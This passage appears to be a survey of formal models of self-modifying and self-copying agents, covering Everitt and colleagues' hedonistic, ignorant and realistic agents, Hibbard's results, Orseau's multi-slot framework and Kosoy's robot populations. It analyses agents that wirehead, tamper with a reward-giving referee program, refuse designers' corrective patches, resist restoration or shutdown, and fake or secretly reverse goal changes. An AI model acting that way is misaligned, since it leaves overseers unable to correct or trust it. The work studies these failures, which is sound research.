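- ignorant agent: the average of u + γ·V(π)
- realistic agent: the average of u + γ·V(π′)

The average is over the possible next percepts, and V is the value of everything after that under the policy in brackets. The ignorant and realistic agents score all later steps with the present function u, while the hedonistic agent scores each step with the function it will have adopted by then.

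A hedonistic agent maximizes its future satisfaction, measured by whatever standard it holds then. An ignorant agent uses its present standard but calculates as if it would keep its present policy. A realistic agent also uses its present standard, but takes into account that the new policy will choose the later actions. In an earlier post, Heinisch described agents much like the hedonistic and ignorant ones, and a commenter proposed one like the realistic agent.

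The chess agent, which can exploit a bug to set its utility function to the constant 1, shows the difference. Suppose each time step is a complete round, worth 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9. The agent wins 60 per cent of its rounds while it is trying. After the change, it would have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones, so suppose it would win only 10 per cent. Making the change during a round would not make it play that round any worse.

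If the agent keeps its utility function, all three rules value its future at 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it changes the function:

- The hedonistic agent scores this round and every later one as 1, which comes to 10.
- The ignorant agent scores the future by real wins and expects to go on playing well, so it still gets 6.
- The realistic agent gets 0.6 from this round. The later rounds bring 0.1 each, worth 1 in total from the next round onwards, so the change is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

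| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of setting its utility to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

Measured by real wins, the change is worth 1.5 whichever agent makes it, but only the realistic agent calculates this value. Everitt and colleagues measure all three agents' performance with the original utility function, which they assume correctly captures what the designers want.

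### What Everitt and colleagues proved

Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic agent's choice. Always setting the utility function to the constant 1 is optimal for this agent, whatever has happened so far. This policy scores 1 at every step and so reaches the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ).

The theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly foresees which policy will be in charge later. Such an agent judges the future by its future goals, which score even bad chess as 1, so foreseeing that its successor may play badly does not protect it.

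Heinisch's version of the hedonistic agent has some reason not to change its goal, because it scores the present step by its present goals. Suppose typing the command uses up the current round, which is worth 0.6 to the chess agent, and the agent gains 0.4 in each later round. If one round remains afterwards, the gain is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, less than the 0.6 it would give up, so the agent keeps its goal. If two rounds remain, the gain is 0.36 + 0.324 = 0.684, so the agent makes the change. Heinisch compares this agent to people who choose bliss over the power to act, especially when they have little opportunity to use that power.

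Everitt and colleagues fear that after the change, the agent might care only about surviving to keep receiving its score. They also allow that it might not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open when each outcome would occur. In the chess example, the agent would expect its score to fall from 10 to 6 if the designers restored the old function, so it has a reason to stop them. Its attitude to shutdown depends on how the model treats the end of the interaction. The agent loses all future score when switched off if percepts stop and add nothing to the sum, as in Martin and colleagues' account of death, but it loses none if the constant function keeps scoring 1 while the machine is idle.

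Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that make the same moves in the world and differ only in what modification they make at one step. This is because the agent calculates the later moves as though it had made no modification. It therefore has no reason to prefer leaving its own program alone to damaging it, and might do either.

Outside the model, a modification usually has side effects, and even a tiny one would settle the ignorant agent's choice. If typing the command makes the chess agent miss the current round, the ignorant agent values the change at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and keeps its goal, but only because of the missed round. If the command instead earns a bonus of 0.05 in that round, the agent values the change at 6.05 and accepts it. The change's true value, measured in real wins plus the bonus, is 1.55.

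A commenter on Heinisch's post gave an example in which an outside program changes the agent's goals. The agent sends two letters, each either A or B, and values the sequence AA at 10, AB at −1, BA at 0 and BB at 1. Between the two letters, the program will swap the values of AA and AB. An ignorant agent sends A and expects to send another, but by then it prefers AB, so it sends B and ends up with a sequence worth −1 by its original goals. A realistic agent foresees that it will send B second whatever it sends first, so it starts with B and gets 1. A hedonistic agent sends A and then B, and gets 10 by its new goals.

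Theorem 16 gives a reassuring result for a realistic agent whose original policy is optimal by the realistic value function. The agent may replace that policy, but on the path the agent actually follows, each later policy chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function as those the original policy would have chosen.

The proof works step by step along the chain of policies. Suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent is considering a successor that would act badly after one particular percept. The agent gives every possible percept some probability, so this one bad response makes handing over to the successor less valuable than handing over to the original policy. An agent following an optimal policy would therefore reject this successor. The next policy must then also be optimal, and the same argument applies to the one after it.

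Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is close to a tautology, because they defined these agents as maximising realistic value. This is the utility an agent can expect, judged by its present goals and taking its modifications into account. The theorem still adds something, because the original policy chooses only the first action. Later actions depend on its successors, and the proof shows that none of them can start a decline in performance.

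The theorems also show that Omohundro's argument needs both of its premises. His book-loving agent might become a book-burner by accident if it were ignorant and could not foresee the burning, or might welcome the change if it were hedonistic and judged by its later goals. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers can easily make either mistake. Designers who treat the agent as separate from its environment will typically build an ignorant agent, and those who have it optimise its momentary utility at every step, as in reinforcement learning, give it the same incentive as a hedonistic agent.

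### From one harmless policy to all of them

Hibbard had already proved a version of the reassuring result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). He was working on utility functions that would keep an agent away from the delusion box, and needed to know whether such an agent might still delude itself by rewriting its utility function.

In Hibbard's model, a policy π takes a history h and returns an action a′ together with the next policy π′. Its value is

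v(π, h) = u(h) + γ·v(π′, ha′),

where ha′ is the history with the new action added, and the agent averages over the observations that may follow. The next policy appears on the right-hand side and the utility function stays the same, so this is a realistic agent in the terms that Everitt and colleagues later introduced. The agent, π*, picks whichever action and next policy have the highest value. If several pairs tie and one of them keeps π* in charge, it picks that one.

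Proposition 4 states that this agent never changes its policy. Under the rule about ties, it would switch only to a strictly better policy, which would have to do better than π* after at least one possible observation. But π* picks the best available action and successor after every observation, so no policy can do better.

Hibbard justified the rule about ties by asking why an agent would go to the trouble of modifying itself for no improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that it will gain, has a similar rule. The rule is sensible, but much of the proposition depends on it. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an ignorant agent that followed the rule would never modify itself either, because it regards all modifications as ties. It would be safe only because of how it breaks ties, since it has no idea what a modification does. With the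 bonus of 0.05 in the chess example, the ignorant agent sees a strict gain, so the rule no longer prevents it from modifying itself.

Theorem 16 drops the rule and covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues describe Hibbard's result as showing that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Suppose the chess agent could switch to a policy that opens with a different pawn and wins exactly as often. Hibbard's agent would not switch. A realistic agent in the later model might, but it would still win 60 per cent of its rounds. Everitt and colleagues call such policies "essentially non-modifying". Their version is more useful for safety, because a designer wants to know that no optimal agent will do harm, not just that one harmless optimal agent exists.

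Hibbard argues that an agent can improve its picture of the world without modifying itself, although Proposition 4 might seem to imply that it never would. An agent can't use its present beliefs about the future to evaluate a more accurate set of beliefs, so it has to check which beliefs would have predicted its history. The ordinary rules for learning already do this.

### What the protection leaves out

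Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. In the model, the agent chooses its new policy directly. But a program that edits its own code has to predict how the edit will change its behavior, and its prediction may be wrong.

An imperfect chess program with ten rounds to play is considering a patch that would raise its chance of winning each round after the first from 60 to 70 per cent. The patch also has a probability q of breaking the program, which would then win only 10 per cent of those rounds. Keeping the old program gives 6 expected wins, and installing the patch gives 0.6 + 9 × (0.7 − 0.6q) = 6.9 − 5.4q, so a realistic agent installs it if it believes that q is below one in six. If it believes that q is 0.01 when the true figure is 0.5, it expects about 6.85 wins, but the correct expectation is 4.2. The agent then makes a bad change because it is wrong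 about q, even though it judges by the right goals and considers the right policy for each outcome.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* raised this problem for AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on its time and program length. If someone connected AIXItl's output to its own source code, it would start without a good model of self-modification. The commenter expected it to replace itself very quickly, almost certainly with something useless, and thought the same would happen to any agent that starts without detailed information about its environment. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

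The patch example also differs from the theorem because the theorem starts with an agent whose policy is already optimal and so can't be improved. A real program can be improved, but it has to take risks to do so. Hibbard notes that the model leaves out the agent's physical implementation, which an agent may well want to modify to gain computing power or better sensors.

The theorem also covers only changes an agent makes to itself. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent's source code is even easier to tamper with than a human brain, and that future systems will probably face a huge number of attempts at tampering. If someone alters an agent, it may no longer compute as it assumed it would. Orseau also said that an agent would generally struggle to notice changes to its memory of past events.

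Even without interference, the guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices would produce. After any other history, the successor may behave badly. Suppose the chess agent never sacrifices its queen in the opening. It could hand over to a policy that plays perfectly in every position it will reach but would resign immediately after such a sacrifice. The handover doesn't change the realistic value, because the agent gives no weight to a sacrifice it won't make. This does no harm as long as the agent does exactly what its policy prescribes. But a hardware fault that makes the agent play the wrong move could expose the flaw, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

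The most serious limit concerns the reward channel. Theorem 16 shows that a realistic agent won't change its utility function for the worse, but an agent whose utility function simply reads off the latest reward may still tamper with the source of that reward. Suppose the chess agent has such a function and can spend one round, without reward, editing the referee program so that every later round gives a reward of 1. By its present utility function, this is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Honest play is worth 6, and setting its utility to 1 is still worth only 1.5, because the agent would then no longer try to win or edit the referee program. So the agent leaves its utility function unchanged and edits the referee program.

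The agent's commitment to its current goals makes the problem worse. Suppose the designers offer a patch that would make the agent care about real wins. The agent predicts that, once patched, it would play honestly and collect rewards worth 6. Its current plan is worth 9, so it refuses the patch. The same reasoning leads a realistic agent to resist its designers whenever they try to correct a goal they got wrong.

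Some researchers hold that a rational agent won't wirehead, because it would judge the result by its original goal and see no progress. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, rejects that view and calls wireheading an unsolved problem for rational self-improving systems above a certain capacity. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that if a machine manipulates the register that measures its progress, its designers were mistaken about its goal, which was always to maximise the number in the register.

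On this diagnosis, the theorem and the worry are compatible. The theorem is about preserving whatever goal the agent has, and the worry is that designers will fail to give it the goal they meant. That seems right, but the problem remains just as hard, because a designer who wants to rely on goal preservation has to write the correct goal first. Everitt and colleagues themselves say that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the original utility function is bad.

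### When other agents can read the goals

A realistic agent may also have a good reason to change its goals. Miller and colleagues develop Omohundro's exception for an agent that adopts a desire for revenge and lets its rivals see it. They expect most cases to meet three conditions:

- The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
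- The others can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The title of Miller and colleagues' paper refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In its strong form, the thesis applies to every environment. Miller and colleagues think that an agent surrounded by powerful neighbours would change its goals to influence those neighbours, and that a more intelligent agent would make different changes, so its goals would come to depend on its intelligence.

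They consider an objection to this exception. If acting as the new goals require would serve the agent's old goals better, the agent could act that way without changing its goals, so the change would gain it nothing. They reply that changing goals is itself an action, and other agents may respond to it. In their example, a villain with a gun and a scanner that can read utility functions will shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it changes its goals. The agent can't satisfy the villain by changing only its behaviour, because the scanner would still detect the old goals.

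A more ordinary reason for an agent to rewrite its goals is to make a promise believable. Suppose Alice can be nice or mean to the agent, and the agent promises her a reward for being nice. Her niceness is worth 5 to the agent, and giving the reward lowers its utility by 2. Once Alice has been nice, the agent would gain nothing by giving the reward, so she expects it to break its promise and is mean, and the agent gets 0. Now suppose the agent visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking this promise would lower its utility by 3. Keeping the promise lowers it by only 2, so the agent will keep it. Alice can see this and is nice, and the agent gets 5 − 2 = 3 by its old utility function. A realistic agent would therefore make the change. Threats work the same way, since an agent that has given itself a reason to carry out a punishment that lowers its own utility may never have to do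 so.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 16, because the theorem assumes that percepts depend on the agent's moves and not on its modifications. Alice breaks that assumption by looking at the agent's goals before she acts. Hibbard's proposition doesn't cover this case either, because it requires that the environment can't read the agent's program. The Simpleton Gambit is an extreme case of the same kind if the prize is real and counts toward the agent's present goals. The environment reads the agent's program and rewards the agent based on what the program is, and a realistic agent accepts the offer.

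It is often hard for an agent to foresee which changes to itself would be beneficial. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything less than $80 unbearable will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents get nothing. Suppose that ordinary agents split the money equally with each other and accept $20 from a demanding one, and that a fraction p of opponents are demanding. A demanding agent can then expect 80(1 − p) dollars and an ordinary one 50 − 30p, so becoming demanding raises an agent's expected payoff only if p is below 0.6. At p = 0.6, both kinds expect $32, compared with the $50 each would get if no agent had changed.

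An agent can also be worse off if it makes itself unable to lie. In another of their examples, the agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure raids the fields. If everybody knows that the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its statements and always raids the fields. If the agent has made itself unable to lie, it will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The agent therefore loses the castle whenever it is weak, which is half the time. If losing the castle is more than twice as bad as a raid, the agent does better if it remains able to lie.

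The new goals are also hard to write. An agent could deter blackmailers by making it painful for itself to give in, but it would have to distinguish blackmail from ordinary bargaining. Miller and colleagues point out that a barista also refuses to hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

An agent would probably leave its goals alone if it were so powerful that nobody else's reaction mattered. At the other extreme, many agents with the same technology might compete for scarce resources, in conditions where a slight disadvantage is fatal and nobody can agree to limit the competition. Each agent would then keep giving up more of its original goals to gain influence over the others, until almost nothing of those goals remained. This outcome depends on all of these conditions, and agents that could make binding agreements might stop the process early.

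The exception also requires that other agents can check the change. An agent might show them its code, or let a trusted program inspect the code and report only the utility function. But an agent that can get away with pretending to change does better than one that really changes, because it gets the good treatment and keeps its goals. It might also make a real change but hide code that would later restore the old goals. Other agents have reason to suspect both kinds of deception, and their suspicion reduces what the agent can gain from an honest change.

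An agent can also approve each change in a series and still end up with goals it would have rejected at the start. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that wants only paperclips and an ally that wants only thumbtacks. To secure their alliance, both adopt goals that give equal weight to each. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first machine now hates paperclips, although it approved both changes. It could have prevented this by including in its new goals a rule against any later change that its original goals would reject. But the ally might then have trusted it less, because such a rule could also make it easier for the machine to drop its new interest in thumbtacks.

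## Would an agent copy itself, and whose reward would it then count?

When an agent rewrites its own program, each version has exactly one successor, so it is clear whose future the agent is planning. This is no longer clear when the agent copies itself. Suppose the chess agent starts a second instance of its program on another machine, where a second referee sends the rewards. The two instances have the same code and memories, but from then on they receive different rewards.

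Suppose an agent would earn 0.6 per step on its old machine whether or not it copied itself, and the copy would earn 0.2 per step on a new machine. With γ = 0.9, these futures are worth 6 and 2. An agent that counts only the old machine's reward gets 6 either way, so it is indifferent to making the copy. An agent that adds the two futures gets 8 and makes the copy, while one that averages them gets 4 and declines. The ordinary value function doesn't determine which rule to use, because it assumes a single stream of future reward.

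### The multi-slot framework

Laurent Orseau built a model in which an agent must choose whether to copy itself. *The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) presents the main results without equations, and two of his papers in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014) contain the definitions and proofs.

A slot is a place where an agent's program can run, such as a robot body or a computer. At every time step, three things happen:

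1. The agent in each occupied slot chooses an action.
2. The environment copies agents into other slots, moves them or deletes them, depending on what they did.
3. Each remaining agent receives its own percept, which includes its own reward.

A copy inherits its original's program and whole history. An agent can't see its slot number or the other agents' actions. It can get itself copied only by taking an action that causes the environment to copy it.

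Orseau proposed studying personal identity by experiment. The experimenter offers a rational agent a reward for an action that has some other consequence, such as teleportation. If the agent refuses, it considers whoever would collect the reward to be someone else. Philosophers have long argued about teleporting people, but an engineer can already teleport a robot's mind by moving the running program from one body to another of the same make.

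The known-environment agent AIμ has no single obvious counterpart when agents can copy themselves. A counterpart might count the rewards of its first copy only, of every agent with the same memories, or even of whichever copy does worst. Orseau worked out two main answers.

The copy-centred agent counts all its direct copies and weights them equally. If an action leads to n copies, its value is the average over them of

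reward of the copy + γ × value of that copy's future.

Orseau says this rule can mean either that the agent cares about all its copies equally or that it expects to become one of them and doesn't know which.

The slot-centred agent counts only the rewards that arrive in one slot. In the static version, the slot never changes, and Orseau compares the agent to someone who wants to fill one particular bank account. In the dynamic version, the slot is whichever one the agent believes it currently occupies.

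Under the dynamic version, an agent can disagree with its own successor about what the successor should do. Suppose an agent in slot 1 knows that the environment is about to copy it into slot 2, and that both instances will then see the same thing. Each must pull one of two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 1 in slot 1 and 0 in slot 2, and lever B gives 0.6 in either slot. The agent wants its successor in slot 1 to pull A. But that successor won't know which slot it is in, so it will value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, and pull B. Under Orseau's definition, the agent plans on the choice its successor will actually make, much as a realistic agent does when it considers changing its policy.

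### Adding or averaging

Orseau calls the equal weighting arbitrary. He couldn't give every copy a weight of 1, because the sum might then be infinite. If every agent makes one extra copy of itself at each step, the population doubles, and with γ = 0.9 each step contributes 1.8 times as much as the one before. Two such plans both have infinite value even if one gives every copy twice the reward, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. With steady growth and steady rewards, the total is finite only if the number of successors per agent, multiplied by γ, is below 1.

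*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which each entity can turn into several others, and sums the costs over all the offspring. In one example, a job on a server takes 0.1 hours and has a 30 per cent chance of spawning two more such jobs. The expected total time x satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.3 × 2x, so x is 0.25 hours. By the same equation, a 45 per cent chance would give one hour, and at 50 per cent or more the expected total is infinite.

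Whether a reward maximiser has any reason to copy itself depends largely on whether it adds or averages the copies' rewards. For an agent that averages, ten copies earning 0.6 each are worth the same as one agent earning 0.6, so it makes copies only if the average copy will earn more than the agent would have earned alone. An agent that adds gains from every further copy with a positive reward, provided that the copy doesn't reduce what the others earn. Reward maximisation by itself therefore doesn't imply a drive to replicate. Designers would have to specify how to combine the copies' rewards, which the ordinary theory gives them no reason to consider.

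Averaging also has odd results, because Orseau's agent divides the weight again at every split. If an agent splits into two copies that see different things, and one of them then splits into nine, the copy that stayed single has a weight of 1/2 and each of the nine has 1/18.

How an agent counts its copies' rewards also affects how it bets. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin and duplicates an agent if it lands tails, so that there are two copies after tails and one agent after heads. Without learning the result, every agent present may buy a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. All of them run the same program, so either all buy or none does. An agent that adds the copies' rewards expects ½ × 2 × 0.4 − ½ × 0.6 = 0.1 from buying, and buys. One that averages them expects ½ × 0.4 − ½ × 0.6 = −0.1, and doesn't. The two agree about the coin and about how many tickets will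 be sold. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) looks for the correct decision in such problems instead of calculating a probability, and shows that the decision depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

### Cut and paste

In the simpler of Orseau's two thought experiments, the agent chooses at every step between staying in its slot for a reward of R′ and moving to the next slot for a reward of R. Only one agent exists at any time.

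For the copy-centred agent, the single agent that comes out of the move is its only copy and gets the full weight. The two options are worth

- stay: R′ + γV
- move: R + γV

where V is the value of the future from the next step onwards. V is the same in both lines, because the agent will face the same choice wherever it is. The copy-centred agent therefore moves if and only if R is greater than R′. If staying pays 0.5 and moving pays 0.51, it moves at every step.

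The slot-centred agent refuses to move if staying yields any positive reward. The reward for moving arrives in a slot that the agent doesn't count, so moving is worth 0 to it. With γ = 0.9, it would rather stay and receive 0.01 per step, for a total value of 0.1, than move and have its program receive 1 per step in the other slot.

### Copy, paste and delayed deletion

The other experiment changes one detail. When the agent accepts, the environment copies it into the next slot and leaves the original in place. The copy receives R, while the original receives 0 and the environment deletes it one step later. An agent that declines still stays put and receives R′.

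Let V be the value to the copy-centred agent of accepting every time. Half the weight goes to the copy in the new slot, which gets R and then faces the same choice again. The other half goes to the doomed copy, which gets nothing now and nothing later:

V = ½(R + γV) + ½ × 0

Collecting the terms in V gives V(1 − γ/2) = R/2, and so V = R/(2 − γ). Declining every time is worth R′/(1 − γ). The agent accepts if and only if

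R/(2 − γ) > R′/(1 − γ), which rearranges to R > R′(2 − γ)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, the fraction is 1.1/0.1, so copying must pay more than 11 times as much as staying. The more weight the agent gives to the future, the more it demands:

| Discount factor γ | Copying must pay more than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times as much |
| 0.9 | 11 times as much |
| 0.99 | 101 times as much |

If no reward can exceed 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 that already earns at least 1/11 (about 0.09) will turn down every offer.

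The multiple grows with γ because each acceptance halves the remaining weight. After ten acceptances, the surviving copy carries 1/1,024 of the original weight. The value of always accepting therefore never exceeds R, a single payment, however patient the agent is. The value of staying grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and rises tenfold when γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99.

If we interpret the agent as expecting to become one of its copies, accepting carries an even chance of death, like the risky action in Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment.

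Orseau remarks that even a short-lived copy strongly affects the agent's behaviour, but the factor of 11 comes entirely from averaging the copies' rewards. A short-lived copy that receives nothing adds nothing to a sum, so an agent that added up its copies' rewards would value always accepting at R/(1 − γ) and accept whenever R exceeded R′, just as in cut and paste. The sum is finite here because there are never more than two copies at once. The two experiments leave the world in the same state, apart from one idle copy that lasts a single step. Whether the agent should require 11 times the reward because of that copy depends on a weighting that Orseau chose to keep his sums finite.

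The slot-centred agent refuses this offer too. It would keep its slot for one more step, without reward, and then lose it.

### What a learner concludes from having survived

These agents know how their environment works, whereas ordinary AIXI has to learn this from its history and has no concept of slots or copies.

In cut and paste, AIXI behaves sensibly and, given suitable experience, picks whichever action has brought more reward. It does the same in delayed deletion, so it accepts whenever R exceeds R′, however slightly. An agent that has accepted a hundred times and can still choose has a record of a hundred rewards and no deletions. A hundred other copies each received 0 when their history had led them to expect R. That would have been useful evidence, but the environment deleted each copy before it could make another choice that mattered. AIXI therefore never expects to be the copy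 that the environment deletes. Martin and colleagues' learner comes to underestimate its risk of death in the same way.

| Agent | Cut and paste | Copy, paste and delayed deletion (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred, knows its environment | Accepts if R > R′ | Accepts if R > 11R′ |
| Slot-centred, knows its environment | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ordinary AIXI, after suitable experience | Accepts if R > R′ | Accepts if R > R′ |

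Orseau puts the reader in AIXI's position with a puzzle about two rooms. Tonight a machine will duplicate you in your sleep. One copy will wake in a blue room and receive $100,000, and the other will wake in a red room and be killed painlessly. Most people would hesitate. Now suppose that you have already been forced through this on a thousand nights, without pay, and have woken in the blue room every time. Anyone left to consider tonight's offer must remember the same thing, because every copy that woke in a red room was killed, but the record still makes it tempting to accept. Finally, suppose that the machine will swap the copies' rooms tonight, so that the left-hand copy, which used to wake in the blue room, will wake in the red one. The swap matters only if you think you have been the left-hand copy all along.

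AIXI stays optimistic even with a copy-centred or slot-centred value function. The agent can't learn from its percepts that a second copy ever existed, so Orseau expects these versions to behave much like the ordinary one as long as they consider every computable environment. He therefore restricted them to environments that all offer copying with delayed deletion and differ only in which slots the copies go to. With this information built in, the copy-centred learner behaves the same way as the copy-centred agent that knows its environment, and requires 11 times the reward.

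Suppose R and R′ are equal, and the designers force the static slot-centred learner to follow some fixed rule, such as always accepting or always declining. Orseau proved that if they do this for long enough, the agent will keep following the rule forever after they stop forcing it.

The agent counts only futures in which it has always been in its own slot and stays there. Each step of the forced routine rules out some environments in which the routine would have removed it from its slot. Environments in which departing from the routine would remove it are still possible, because it has never departed. Suppose the environments in which the routine is safe forever have a total weight of 0.8, and of that 0.8, a weight of 0.1 belongs to environments in which any departure is fatal. With a reward of 0.6 per step and γ = 0.9, keeping to the routine is worth at least 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Departing from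 it is worth at most (0.7 + ε) × 6, where ε is the weight of the environments in which the routine will still go wrong one day. Once ε falls below 0.1, the agent keeps to the routine, so it copies itself only if the designers always made it do so.

An agent can't always tell from its experience how many copies of it exist. Orseau describes an environment that duplicates every agent at every step, showing 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. After t steps there are 2^t agents, and every possible string of t zeros and ones is the history of exactly one of them. Some agent therefore has a history that looks just like a long game of chess. No agent can ever rule this environment out, but actions there don't affect what the copies observe, so the possibility of being in it gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

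### Copies that never meet

All these results assume that what happens to a copy depends only on its own history, its latest action and the slots involved, so the copies can't talk, trade, fight or share work. Orseau imposed this condition to avoid AIXI's difficulty predicting a second agent like itself, which was still an open problem when he wrote.

The assumption rules out most of what makes replication interesting. In delayed deletion, the copy due to be deleted can't object or ask the other for help, even though their interests conflict from the moment they separate. Two copies also can't compete for one reward channel. If a single button sent reward to only one machine, two copies of a selfish reward maximiser would each want the reward for itself. Their aims would differ even though their programs were identical, because "my reward" refers to a different reward stream in each.

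In Orseau's framework, a static slot-centred agent gains nothing by copying itself. Its copies would all care about the same slot as the original, but a copy elsewhere can do nothing for that slot. Orseau notes that a definition without this limitation would have to take account of what other agents do.

### Kosoy's population of robots

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a different way of counting. In her model, the anthropic Markov decision process, an action can turn one robot into several, each in its own state. The robots are ordinary reinforcement learners that remember their histories. To score a policy, Kosoy draws one robot at random from the population at some late time and measures the utility in its history.

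Weighting all existing robots equally favours agents that copy themselves more. Suppose 100 robots each enter a lottery, one wins, and the winner then makes 99 copies of itself. There are now 199 robots, and 100 of them remember winning. A robot picked at random has about a 50 per cent chance of being a winner, although only one ticket in a hundred won. For Orseau's copy-centred agent, the chance of winning stays at 1 per cent regardless of any copying after the win.

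Self-replication also complicates learning. Kosoy's simplest example has two states and no choices. A robot in state 0 moves to state 1, and a robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. Starting from one robot in state 0, there are two robots at step 2: one went from state 1 back to state 0, and the other stayed in state 1. At step 3, the first has one successor and the second has two. The share of robots that remember staying in state 1 at step 2 is therefore 1/2 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 3, so no single ordinary probability for that event matches both shares.

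In this example the share eventually settles at about 0.618. When the robots have choices, the share may depend on what they do afterwards. Suppose one action sends any robot to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. Two thirds of the population will remember having landed in state 0 if the robots there then duplicate themselves, but only one third will if the robots in state 1 duplicate themselves instead. The apparent odds of a past event therefore depend on a later decision, which can't happen in the environments that AIXI considers.

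Kosoy's remedy is infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent works with a set of probability distributions. She explains in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that the agent maximises its expected utility in the worst case, as if an adversary chose the distribution from the set. In the copying model, the adversary picks a time and guesses the robots' policy. It simulates the population up to that time, draws one robot at random and feeds that robot's history to the agent step by step. An agent that departs from the guessed policy gets the maximum reward from then on, so the adversary gains nothing by guessing wrong.

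Kosoy argues that the average robot could learn to behave well in such a world, and that the same reasoning works for any fixed way of weighting the population. If so, the robots could learn without first deciding how to count minds. But she only sketched the argument informally, and left open whether the result matches the best average utility a population could achieve. The designers would still have to choose a weighting to say which policy is best, since a policy can make the average robot a lottery winner without producing any more prizes.

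### Copies as a means to an end

Much of this difficulty comes from selfish reward. A utility function over states of the world needn't mention the agent. Suppose an agent wants as many trees planted as possible, and can plant 10 a day with its present hardware or 11 a day with better hardware elsewhere. If moving doesn't itself reduce planting, the agent moves, even if the transfer creates an extra copy that stands idle for a step before somebody deletes it. It doesn't need the new hardware to allow 110 trees a day, because the idle copy doesn't change how many trees are planted. Since only the trees count, the agent would also let somebody delete it if its copies could finish the work without it.

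For this agent, a copy is one more tool, and it makes one whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a task is worth 1 if anybody completes it, each copy independently succeeds with probability 0.5, and each costs 0.1 to run. With n copies, the net value is 1 − 0.5^n − 0.1n:

| Copies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net value | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.54 |

Three is the best number. If one copy were certain to succeed, a second would be a waste.

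In *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a problem of this form, summing the penalties over all the copies but counting only the best copy's success. In their test world, an agent could send up to three copies across bridges that differed in length and width, and random noise could push a copy off the edge. Without noise, the agent learned to send one copy. It generally sent more as the noise increased and fewer as the penalty for each step increased. When noise and penalties were both high, it mostly went back to one, since even sending three did not make a successful crossing reliable.

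The ability to copy itself also changes which actions an agent should take. Wolfe and colleagues compared a steady option with an average payoff of 10 to an erratic one with an average payoff of 5. A single agent does better with the steady option. If two copies can try and only the better result counts, two steady attempts yield about 10.6 on average and two erratic ones about 22. An agent with disposable copies can therefore reasonably take risks that would be foolish for a single agent.

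These copies also acted independently once they had left the start. An agent with a goal about the world has further reasons to replicate, because its copies can divide the work, guard each other or run where a limit on the original doesn't apply. It also has a reason to make sure the copies keep its goal, and Omohundro's argument about protecting goals then applies to every copy. The agent can have these reasons without valuing its own survival or regarding the copies as itself, but its goal must really be about the world. The goal "that this chess program wins" refers to a particular program, just as "my reward" refers to a particular agent, so copying makes both ambiguous.

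People copy language models all the time, and what these models treat as themselves is an empirical question. *The Artificial Self* (2026) lists several candidates, including a single conversation, the trained weights, a persona, a line of successive models and all the running instances together. It reports that models generally prefer coherent identities, that different models favour different ones, and that telling a model to adopt another identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it another goal. A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, found that models assigned an incoherent identity in their instructions may prefer to keep it even when offered a coherent one, though the effect was weaker in the more capable models tested.

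## Can a changed or copied agent escape a restriction placed on the original?

Designers can restrict an agent by giving it few actions, capping the time it spends on each decision, or subtracting points when it disturbs the world. An agent that rewrites itself or builds a successor may escape some of these limits. Whether it has a reason to try depends largely on which part of the agent contains the limit.

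### Where designers can put a restriction

A formal agent offers four main places for a restriction:

- the set of actions, as when a chess program can submit only legal moves
- the decision procedure, meaning the steps that lead from the agent's goal to an action, as when a filter discards certain plans
- the horizon, which determines how much of the future counts
- the utility function, as when the agent loses points for every vase that breaks

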